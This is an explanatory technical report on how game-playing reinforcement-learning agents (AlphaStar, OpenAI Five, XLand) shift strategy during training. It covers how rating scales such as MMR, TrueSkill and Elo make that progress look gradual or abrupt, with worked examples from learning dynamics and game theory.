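# Strategy shifts and capability jumps in the training of AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and XLand agents

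## Three training projects and the question of jumps

Between 2018 and 2021, the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI trained AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the XLand agents to play games. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI Five plays the team game Dota 2, and the XLand agents play many small games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. In all three projects, neural networks learned by playing, often with or against copies of themselves, their own earlier versions, or other networks in the same training process. The way they played changed during training, sometimes quickly. It is harder to tell whether their overall strength also rose in jumps.

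People cite game-playing systems when they argue over whether AI will advance gradually or abruptly. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects gradual progress because he thinks someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) includes an opposing argument based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which some people regard as a sudden break with earlier progress. AI Impacts had not checked that claim, and doubted that much could be inferred about AI in general from a single such case.

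### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation, such as a list of the units visible on a map, and chooses an action. At some steps it also receives a reward, a number its designers have tied to the result they want. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on observations. In the systems described here, the policy is a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

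Training adjusts the parameters to make actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected, and less likely if they brought less. Each adjustment is small, but a long training run makes an enormous number of them. An agent here means such a network together with its current parameters. A saved copy is an agent whose parameters the engineers froze at some point in training, so it can still play but no longer learns.

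### Self-play and populations

A program learning a competitive game needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against its own current version, and often against past versions too, so the opponent stays about as good as the learner as it improves. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) traces the method to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992, and names forgetting as the best-known drawback of self-play. An agent that only has to beat its latest self may lose the ability to beat older versions, and can end up cycling between strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back.

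Self-play also makes progress hard to measure from training games, because an agent that plays its own current version wins about half its games throughout training. To find out whether it has improved, researchers have to test it against fixed opponents.

Population training means training a set of agents side by side. Agents can play against other members of the population, which exposes them to a wider range of play than playing only against themselves. They can also copy one another. In DeepMind's population-based training, the system periodically compares the agents. When one is clearly better than another, the weaker agent receives the stronger one's parameters and continues training with slightly altered settings. Someone tracking only the weaker agent would see its ability jump when the parameters were copied, although no network had learned anything at that moment.

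### What a rating means

A rating system gives every player a number and adjusts the numbers until the differences between them fit the results of games. Elo, which comes from chess, is the best-known system. StarCraft II has its own, called MMR (Match Making Rating), and OpenAI used one called TrueSkill. Only the differences between ratings matter, because the zero point is arbitrary. For the ratings used within AlphaStar's training, DeepMind set zero at the Elite bot, one of the computer opponents that come with StarCraft II. OpenAI set zero at an agent that acts randomly.

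What a gap means depends on the scale. The model behind MMR, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, obtained from the game's maker, Blizzard, gives the chance that player A beats player B as

P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / (400 · √(2 + u_A² + u_B²)) )

Here r is a player's rating and u, a number between 0.1 and 1, is the uncertainty about it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that turns zero into 50% and larger numbers into probabilities closer to 100%. When both uncertainties are at their minimum, the denominator is 568. A lead of 100 points then predicts winning about 57% of games, 200 points about 64%, 568 points about 84%, and 1,000 points about 96%. When both uncertainties are at their maximum, the denominator is 800, and a 568-point lead predicts winning only 76%.

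The model fits real play well. Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the 200 most recent matches of Dario Wünsch, a professional player, and got a rating of 6,334, close to the average of 6,336 that Blizzard's servers reported. They also found that AlphaStar's results against people closely followed the predicted curve.

A TrueSkill point represents a much larger difference in skill than a point on Blizzard's scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games, and a gap of 10 to about 85%. On OpenAI's scale, a hand-written script that can defeat beginners is rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions is rated 254. A rise of 100 points is therefore modest on Blizzard's scale, but on OpenAI's it is enough for the stronger player to win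 almost every game.

A rating also depends on the pool of opponents, because it summarizes a player's results against them in one number. When strategies beat one another in a cycle, no single number per player can reproduce the results.

### StarCraft II and AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a real-time war game. Competitive matches are usually between two players, each of whom chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources that the player spends on buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each side sees only what its own units can see, so players scout and choose their armies partly by guessing what the opponent is building. A match lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with roughly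 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

DeepMind first trained an AlphaStar network for each race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22% of the rankings. It then trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward at the end of the game of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and some extra rewards for following building plans taken from human games. Throughout this stage, it penalized the agents for departing from the imitating network's choices. This was meant to help the agents explore, because an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random experiment would almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well.

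Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were exploiters. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole collection of players. The system regularly saved copies of all twelve agents and kept them available as opponents, which produced almost 900 distinct players. Vinyals and colleagues call the learners and saved copies together the league.

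"AlphaStar" here means the three main agents of that league, which reached Grandmaster, the top division of the public rankings. An earlier version beat two professional players in December 2018, but under easier conditions. Its view was not restricted to a camera, the limits on how fast it could act were looser, and it played only one race on one map. The later league started from the imitating networks and reused no agents from the earlier experiments.

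### Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, with bases in opposite corners of a square map. A team wins by destroying the other's central building, the "ancient". Each player controls a single hero with its own abilities. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers walk from each base towards the other, and heroes collect gold and other resources from them to gain items and stronger abilities. As in StarCraft II, much of the map stays hidden. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made about 20,000 choices for each hero.

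OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2 that used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded a few items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, controlled which items heroes bought and the order in which they acquired abilities. Five copies of one network each controlled one of the team's five heroes. The copies had identical parameters, but each kept its own memory of the game and received a signal identifying its hero.

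OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without human games, in a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The run came to 180 days of actual training, excluding restarts and returns to earlier versions. The agent played its current version in 80% of games and a past version in the other 20%. Each past version i had a score q_i, and the chance p_i of drawing it was proportional to e^(q_i). When the current agent beat that version, the score fell by 0.01/(N·p_i), where N is the number of past versions. When it lost, the score didn't change. The system therefore drew old versions less often as they became easy to beat, relative to those that were still hard to beat. Dividing by p_i compensates for the fact that some versions were drawn more often than others.

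The project's history is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the agent was rewarded for much besides winning, such as collecting resources and keeping heroes alive, so its strength could change without a matching change in reward. An OpenAI engineer found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, although the reward was about the same. Second, the game and the network both changed during the run. Dota 2 received updates, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and inputs. To avoid starting again each time, the engineers used a technique they called surgery, which changes a network or its game in mid-training while keeping the skill already learned. They did this more than twenty times. A bend in the curve may therefore come from the engineers' changes rather than from anything the agent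 discovered.

The run ended shortly after OpenAI Five defeated OG, the reigning world champions, in April 2019.

### XLand and its generations of agents

DeepMind built XLand, a generator of games, to train agents that could cope with tasks they had never met. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines a task as a combination of a world, a game and the other players present. A world is a landscape of tiles and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries a gadget that can either freeze one of these objects for five seconds or remove an object or another player for three seconds. An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps.

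The generator builds each player's goal by joining simple relations, such as being near, holding, seeing or standing on something, with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see an opponent. In two-player hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay unseen. A player earns a reward of 1 at every time step in which its goal holds, and nothing otherwise. Players know their own goals but not each other's. A game can be competitive, cooperative or something in between, depending on how the players' goals fit together.

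DeepMind trained five generations of agents, each a population in which the stronger agents served as models for the weaker ones, as described above. From the second generation on, agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, then continued learning from their own play. At first, their only fellow players were one that never moved and one that moved at random. The best agents of earlier generations were later added as fellow players, which Stooke and colleagues compare to AlphaStar's league. The training tasks also changed, because the system kept discarding those that were too easy or too hard for the agent being trained. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), an agent of the final generation went through 200 billion training steps across 3.4 million tasks, 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

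Because there were so many different tasks, Stooke and colleagues compared agents at a range of percentiles instead of using a single rating. They divided an agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best obtainable score, then took the 51 percentiles of the results from the 0th (the lowest score) to the 50th (the median). The 10th percentile, for example, is the highest score among the agent's worst tenth of games. One agent counts as better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more. So if one agent is more reliable on hard games and the other scores higher on ordinary ones, neither counts as better.

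The three projects differ in where the opponents came from. Only AlphaStar had a league with exploiters, agents trained to find other agents' weaknesses. OpenAI Five was a single learning agent that played against current and past versions of itself. XLand had populations of agents in successive generations, but no exploiters. Evidence about what exploiters do therefore applies directly only to AlphaStar, and to the other two projects by analogy.

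### Strategy shifts and capability jumps

A strategy shift is a change in what an agent does, such as which units it builds, whether or not the agent becomes stronger. A capability jump is a rise in strength, on a stated measure, that is much faster than the earlier trend. This second definition is adapted from AI Impacts, which defines a discontinuity in technology as an advance that pushes a measure of progress well above what past progress would predict. AI Impacts expresses the size of a discontinuity in years of earlier progress, but days or weeks are more natural units for a training run.

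Strategy shifts and capability jumps can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent for a game like StarCraft II fights with ground troops and gains 15 MMR points a week. Over one weekend it switches to aircraft, and its rating keeps climbing at the same rate. Spectators would see a different style of play, but there has been no capability jump. Now suppose instead that the agent keeps the same mix of ground troops, learns to pull damaged units out of the line of fire, and gains 450 points in a day. That is thirty weeks of progress at the old rate, and by Blizzard's formula the agent would now beat the previous day's copy in about 79% of games. This is a capability jump, but it would not appear in a record of which units the agent builds.

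The agent's behaviour must have changed in the second case, because its results improved. An observer who counted retreats instead of units would have reported a strategy shift there as well. Claims about shifts are only as reliable as the description of play they are based on, just as claims about jumps depend on the measure of strength and on a judgement about where the earlier trend was heading.

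When an agent scores on a task for the first time, there is no earlier trend to compare the score with, and the proportional increase from zero is infinite. AI Impacts separates such beginnings from breaks in an existing trend, because any quantity that grows from zero must have a first increase. The same caution applies to XLand, where one of the main measures is the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward.

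A jump within a training run is a difference between an agent and a copy of it saved a few days earlier. The debate over whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt is mostly about the difference between one finished system and the next. An agent can improve sharply during training, entirely between two releases, without making the later system a surprise.

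## How gradual learning can produce an abrupt change of strategy

Each training update changes a network's parameters only slightly, but small changes can add up to a sudden change in play. As an agent's opponents gradually change, the best reply to them may switch at some threshold. A rarely used strategy may spread slowly at first and then quickly. An agent may also have to play worse for a while before it reaches a better strategy. These mechanisms affect strength differently, and some change how an agent plays with little effect on its results.

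### When the best reply changes

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and its opponents play rock 50% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 30%. The agent's best reply is paper. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 per game on average, while rock scores 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 and scissors scores 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30.

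Now let the opponents take up paper as well. Its share x grows, while rock and scissors shrink in proportion, so rock's share is 0.625(1 − x) and that of scissors is 0.375(1 − x). The average rewards become

paper: 0.625(1 − x) − 0.375(1 − x) = 0.25(1 − x)

scissors: x − 0.625(1 − x) = 1.625x − 0.625

Paper and scissors are equally good replies when the opponents play paper about 46.7% of the time (x ≈ 0.467). At 46% the best reply is still paper, but at 47% it is scissors, so a small change in how the opponents play can change the best reply to a different move.

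At the threshold, paper and scissors both earn about 0.13, so an agent that switches gains nothing at that moment. Its reward had been falling slowly as paper spread, and after the switch it starts to rise. A record of the agent's moves would therefore show an abrupt shift in strategy with no jump in capability, since its reward changes direction but not level at the switch.

The agent in this example always plays the best reply, but a network in training only moves towards that reply, at a speed that depends on how often it already plays it.

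### Slow take-up of a rare strategy

Suppose an agent chooses between an old strategy and a new one that earns a constant D more reward per game. The agent uses the new strategy with probability p, which the network computes by applying the softmax function to an adjustable number θ, called a logit. For two choices, this gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p is almost 0 when θ is very negative and almost 1 when θ is large and positive.

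Policy gradient, the family of learning rules that includes AlphaStar's, moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, at a speed equal to the slope. The expected reward rises by D per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of θ, so θ moves at speed p(1 − p)D. Multiplying by p(1 − p) once more gives the speed of p itself:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²D

When p is small, the speed is nearly proportional to p². The new strategy spreads about 80 times more slowly when it is used 1% of the time than when it is used 10% of the time. Solving the equation gives the times below, in units of 1/D. The last column is for replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which dp/dt = p(1 − p)D.

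| Use of the new strategy | Policy gradient | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| From 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.4 |
| From 10% to 90% | 27 | 4.4 |
| From 90% to 99% | 95 | 2.4 |

p takes about 95 units of time to rise from 1% to 10%, but only about 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. Because the expected reward rises linearly with p, it also climbs about 30 times faster in the second period. So, unlike in the switch from paper to scissors, slow take-up can produce a capability jump along with the strategy shift, at least against opponents who don't change.

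*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the slow start to the extra factor of p, which replicator dynamics lacks. (The paper gives each action its own logit. With two actions, this halves all the policy-gradient times in the table but doesn't change their ratios.) It illustrates the problem with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins if two coins match and its opponent wins if they differ. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the learner almost never plays tails, so policy gradient is slow to make tails likely again.

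The delay gets much worse if the learner has a third option that always forfeits the round. The learner's shortfall compared with the best single action then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall stays constant for Hedge, a rule that adds up what each action would have earned and favours the highest totals. This matters for self-play because opponents keep changing, and a strategy that an agent has rightly dropped may become good again.

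An agent's initial policy can matter as much as the rewards. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent initially chooses the worst action 94% of the time. If it initially chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it gets close to the best policy within 100 updates. If those two figures are swapped, it first moves to the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. It then switches almost completely to the best action, but its reward rises only from about 0.9 to 1.0.

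*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes this delay as self-trapping. While the agent mostly plays the second-best action, its occasional plays of the worst one lower its average reward to below 0.9. The second-best action's reward is therefore above average, and because the agent plays that action nearly all the time, its logit grows at almost full speed. The best action's logit also grows, but more slowly because the action has a low probability.

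Their remedy gives less weight to actions that are both rare and worse than average. They prove that in its limiting form, which ignores every below-average action, the time to escape a plateau grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the favoured action initially is than the best one. The proof covers agents that store separate numbers for every situation. The guarantee can fail for neural networks, which share parameters between situations, although a small network learning to recognize handwritten digits still recovered faster with the new rule. The time an agent spends on a plateau therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

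These calculations also assume exact gradients. A real agent estimates them from the games it plays, so a strategy it uses in 1% of games provides only 1% of the data.

### Exploration barriers

Unlike in the cases so far, a new strategy often starts out worse than the old one. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that is skilled with ground troops and does worse when it first tries aircraft. An agent is also unlikely to complete even a short plan by chance. If a plan needs ten unusual choices in a row and the agent makes each with probability one half, it completes the plan in about one game in a thousand.

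An invented example shows why ordinary learning gets stuck on a weaker strategy. Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games with ground troops. It wins only 20% with aircraft at first, but would win 90% with full skill. If its win rate rises evenly with skill, aircraft become the better choice only once the agent has about 57% of that skill. Until then, learning pushes it to build fewer aircraft, so it gets less practice with them. It needs something to keep it practising, such as a reward for following human building plans.

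After an agent crosses the barrier, its win rate may rise gradually or jump, depending on when it switches strategies. At 57% skill with aircraft, both strategies win 60% of games, so an agent that switches then keeps improving from 60%. If it keeps using ground troops until it has fully mastered aircraft, its win rate jumps from 60% to 90% when it switches. This could happen if the agent practises aircraft in a small share of its games and adopts them slowly. It could also happen if another member of a population does the practising and the agent then receives that member's parameters.

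### Cycles and transitive strength

An agent can also change its strategy again and again without getting stronger. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, analyse games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options. They write φ(v, w) for the result when agent v plays agent w, with positive numbers meaning that v wins. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and the result is the difference:

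φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely cyclic game, each agent's average result against all possible opponents is zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Self-play works well in the transitive part of a game, where an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The agent's opponents improve along with it. A fixed weak opponent would soon stop being useful, because an agent that already wins nearly every game learns almost nothing from winning another.

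The cyclic part is different, as Balduzzi and colleagues show with their "disc game". Each agent is a point on a disc, and the result of v against w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, where the subscripts mark horizontal and vertical position. Each agent beats opponents up to half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. To beat its current self, an agent at the edge of the disc has to move clockwise. If it keeps doing this, it loses to its starting version once it has gone more than half a turn, and after a full turn it is back where it began, even though it beat its previous version at every step.

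Cycles can also make a change of strategy look like a capability jump. If an agent plays only against opponents who choose rock, switching from rock to paper takes it from drawing every game to winning every game. It would seem much stronger until someone tested it against scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if an agent looks inferior within a limited set of opponents, it may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from that set.

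### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown introduced in 1951, is the classic way to stop players from chasing each other in cycles. Each player works out how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating.

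The guarantee covers the players' average strategies, but the actions they choose each round can keep switching abruptly forever. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives an exact pattern for rock-paper-scissors with particular starting scores. The players repeat one action for a run of rounds, then the next, then the third, and then begin a new cycle with longer runs. In cycle q, counting from zero, the runs last 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds. By cycle 100, they play one action more than 300 times in a row and then switch to another from one round to the next. Meanwhile, their average strategies move steadily closer to equilibrium, and the amount they could gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. The same process can therefore produce abrupt shifts in the players' latest choices and gradual improvement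 in their averages.

That steady improvement can be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play always converges at least as fast as 1/√t. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game that has ten actions per player. The error in that game shrinks only as t^(−1/3), even though there are no ties between best replies after the first round. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that there is no general limit on how slow convergence can be. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they built a game in which the error shrinks as t^(−1/k). Halving the error takes four times as many rounds when k is 2, and 256 times as many when k is 8.

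Even the averages may not settle on one strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which a player has a range of equally good equilibrium strategies. In one example, the player can choose the first of two actions anywhere between 25% and 75% of the time without becoming easier to exploit. Moon proves that, in a class of such games, a player who starts without prior beliefs gets ever closer to this range but never settles on one strategy within it.

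### Policy-space response oracles

In StarCraft or Dota 2, nobody can list all the strategies and calculate a best reply. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a growing set of trained agents. Their method, policy-space response oracles, repeats a loop:

1. Play the saved agents against one another and record the average results in a table.
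2. Use the table to decide how often each saved agent should serve as an opponent.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
4. Add the new agent to the set.

Several older methods differ only in how often an agent trains against each opponent. Iterated best response always uses the opponent's latest saved agent, and fictitious play uses all saved agents equally often. Ordinary independent learning uses only the agent that the other side is currently training. Double oracle takes the frequencies from the Nash mixture, the blend of saved agents that is hardest for any single opponent to exploit. OpenAI Five set the frequencies to mix current and past opponents, and AlphaStar set them to favor opponents that its agents still struggled to beat.

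Double oracle can produce a jump in a very small game such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the population starts with one agent that always plays rock. The best reply is paper, so the method adds a paper agent, and the Nash mixture becomes all paper. It then adds a scissors agent, and the mixture becomes one third of each. All rock loses every game to paper, and all paper loses every game to scissors, but no opponent can beat the even mixture on average. The population's worst-case result therefore improves only when scissors is added. In a game with very many strategies, a single addition may not matter as much.

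Lanctot and colleagues also found that agents can learn strategies that work well only with the partners they trained with. They trained pairs of agents in a laser-tag game and repeated the training with different random numbers. When they matched agents from separate runs, average rewards fell by 34% on the smallest map and by 72% on the largest. With a parallel approximation of their method, the drops were about 6% and 15%. An improvement seen with training partners may therefore shrink or disappear with other agents.

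Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another way to choose opponents. Each agent in the Nash mixture trains only against members that it already beats or draws with, so that it builds on its strengths. In rock-paper-scissors, training against weaknesses instead makes the agents more alike, because rock learns to deal with paper by becoming more like scissors. In two games in which players divide limited resources, their method produced stronger populations than fictitious play, replies to the Nash mixture, or self-play, whose final agent did worst.

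### The spinning-top hypothesis

Whether cycles slow training depends on how common they are at the agent's level of skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top, where skill matters more than style.

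Czarnecki and colleagues prove only part of this, that enormous cycles exist. In their proof, each player spends the opening on harmless moves that spell out an identifying number, and reads the opponent's number in the same way. Both then look up the pair of numbers in a table fixed in advance and play out the result written there. If each player can send n bits while either side can still win, then 2ⁿ strategies can produce any table of results, including one giant cycle. In Go, players can signal by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which allows at least 1,000 bits and therefore a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The paper's figure for ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota 2 is at least 36,000 bits.

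The players lose on purpose whenever the table requires it, so nobody would play like this to win. Czarnecki and colleagues rely on data from nine games to argue that cycles become rarer near the top, which the proof doesn't establish. Eight are small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and two sizes each of Go and Quoridor. For each of these, they created about 1,000 computer players of widely varying strength, including some that tried to lose, and played them against one another. They then found the Nash mixture, set its members aside as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the remaining players. The clusters were largest at middling strength, as the hypothesis predicts.

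The ninth game was StarCraft II, and its data came from the players in AlphaStar's league. This evidence is weaker, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, because the league was built by repeatedly searching for agents that beat earlier ones. The earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose, because every later agent trained to beat them and they never learned to defend themselves. The shape may therefore result from AlphaStar's training rather than from StarCraft II itself.

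If the hypothesis holds, it explains why populations help. In an idealized case, strategies form layers, each strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. An agent that has to beat only its predecessor can cycle within its layer forever. If a population contains every strategy in the layer, a new agent that beats all of them must come from a higher layer. Layers near the top are smaller, so a smaller population is enough there. An agent that starts by imitating skilled people also starts higher up and can avoid the largest layers.

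Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with a simulation that used the recorded results. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest available player that beat the current members on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but in nearly all the games, populations above a critical size reached the strongest ones. They call this a "phase change", meaning a difference between runs with different population sizes rather than a sudden rise during one run. The layered picture suggests that, within a run, strategies change for periods without getting stronger and then move to a higher layer. The size of that step depends on how far apart the layers are, which the theory doesn't specify.

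In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using a collection of more than a billion games from two chess websites. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and compared the groups' results. Cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700. In a simulation like that of Czarnecki and colleagues, populations of 50 or more groups converged on the strongest.

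This test is limited because each rating group mixes players with many different styles, so the study can't show one opening or style of attack beating another. Sanjaya and colleagues also filled in missing match-ups with the results that Elo ratings predict, which never contain cycles. Match-ups are probably missing most often at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the filled-in results alone could make both ends of the shape look narrower.

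### From possible jumps to actual ones

The theory shows that gradual learning can produce abrupt strategy shifts and, under some conditions, capability jumps. Whether AlphaStar, OpenAI Five or the XLand agents had such jumps depends on facts the theory doesn't supply: how rarely an agent used a strategy before adopting it, how much better the strategy was, and whether opponents adapted before the agent could benefit.

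Real agents also learn many things at once. Suppose an agent learns 100 skills, each worth 1% of its final strength and each following the slow-then-fast curve worked out above. If the skills take off one after another at regular intervals, the agent's overall strength rises in a nearly straight line, even though each skill improves abruptly. If one skill accounts for half the gain, or many skills depend on the same discovery, overall strength can jump. To tell these cases apart, researchers need records of how often the agent used each strategy during training and measurements of its strength over the same period.

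## How the choice of measure makes progress look smooth or abrupt

The same training run can look gradual on one measure and abrupt on another. An agent's win rate against a fixed opponent usually stays near 0% until the two are close in strength, climbs over a fairly short period, and then stays near 100%. A rating based on the same games may rise steadily throughout.

### Rerun on two scales

Rerun, an agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the main OpenAI Five run had ended, shows how large the difference can be. Berner and colleagues give its TrueSkill rating on five days of training. To turn these ratings into win rates, suppose that each side's performance varies from game to game and that the side that performs better wins. If the variation follows a normal curve, the chance that player A beats player B is

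P(A beats B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / s )

This is Blizzard's formula with a fixed denominator, s. On OpenAI's scale, a gap of 8.3 points means winning 80% of games, and Φ(0.842) = 0.80, so s is 8.3/0.842, or about 9.86. A 10-point gap then gives a win rate of 84.5%, which agrees with the 85% OpenAI reports.

The table applies the formula to OpenAI's hand-written script (rated 105), the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions (254), and a hypothetical opponent rated 221, halfway between Rerun's ratings on days 13 and 20.

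| Day | Rerun's rating | Wins against 105 | Wins against 221 | Wins against 254 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 210 | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| 20 | 232 | 100% | 87% | 1% |
| 33 | 245 | 100% | 99% | 18% |
| 42 | 258 | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Between days 13 and 20, Rerun's win rate against the opponent rated 221 rose from 13% to 87%. Its rating rose by only 22 points that week, or about 3 a day, compared with 16 a day before that. Progress therefore jumped when measured by win rate against this opponent but slowed when measured by rating. The date of the jump also depends on the opponent. Against the version that beat the champions, the big rise in win rate comes after day 33.

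The choice of opponent also affects how sudden the jump looks. Raising the win rate from 10% to 90% against any opponent takes a gain of about 25 rating points. That is less than two days of training at Rerun's average pace over the first 13 days, but about three weeks at its pace over the last 22.

Berner and colleagues suspect that OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly early in training partly because of the rating scale, since learning to beat weak agents consistently is easier but earns as many points as a much harder improvement later. Rerun's first 210 points amount to about 25 steps, with an agent at each step beating one from the step before in 80% of games.

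These win rates are estimates. OpenAI's published TrueSkill settings on their own would give a steeper curve, on which the opponent rated 221 goes from winning 97% of games to winning 3%. Four smaller runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, and a lead of that size gives a 58% chance of winning. The five ratings also don't show what happened between their dates. Apart from day 0, those dates were also when OpenAI began changing one of Rerun's training settings.

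### What a single rating hides

Elo uses a slightly different curve, P = 1/(1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B)/400)), but like TrueSkill, it reduces each player to one number. Under Elo, odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of results exactly only if this rule holds for every set of three players.

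Elo ratings cannot represent cycles such as the one in rock-paper-scissors. All three moves get the same rating, which predicts that every match is even, although paper always beats rock. Real programs can also form cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results for versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version with a policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy version won every game against Zen, another Go program, yet Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended rating, which uses two extra numbers per player to describe the player's place in cycles, predicted all three winners correctly.

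Elo ratings converge to values at which each player's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Different results can add up to the same totals, so an agent's play can change a great deal while its rating stays the same. Suppose an agent plays equally often against two equally rated opponents, one that attacks early and one that builds up slowly, and wins half its games against each. It then learns a counter-strategy that wins 90% of games against the early attacker but only 10% against the other. Its total wins and its rating stay the same.

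An agent's rating can also change when the mix of opponents changes, even if no agent plays differently. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. Their ratings are equal. Adding an exact copy of C gives B two easy opponents and A two hard ones. An Elo fit to all four players then puts B about 180 points above A and predicts that B will win 74% of its games against A, although it actually wins 1%. A training system that regularly saves copies of its agents keeps adding near-duplicates of this kind.

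*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses another trio of players to show that ratings can mislead even without cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C in 55% of games, while B beats C in 95%. A is the best player, since it beats both of the others more often than not, but B wins more games in total, and Elo rates B about 77 points above A. If B and A were successive versions of one agent, its rating would fall when it learned to beat every opponent.

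OpenAI limited this error by trying to test each new version only against reference agents rated within 10 points of it. However, most of the 83 reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history, so a weakness that none of them could exploit would not lower the rating.

### Nash averaging and relative population performance

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which scores each agent by its average result against the Nash mixture. Copies of an agent no longer distort the scores. If scissors appears twice in rock-paper-scissors, the most even Nash mixture gives rock and paper a third each and each copy of scissors a sixth, so every agent scores zero.

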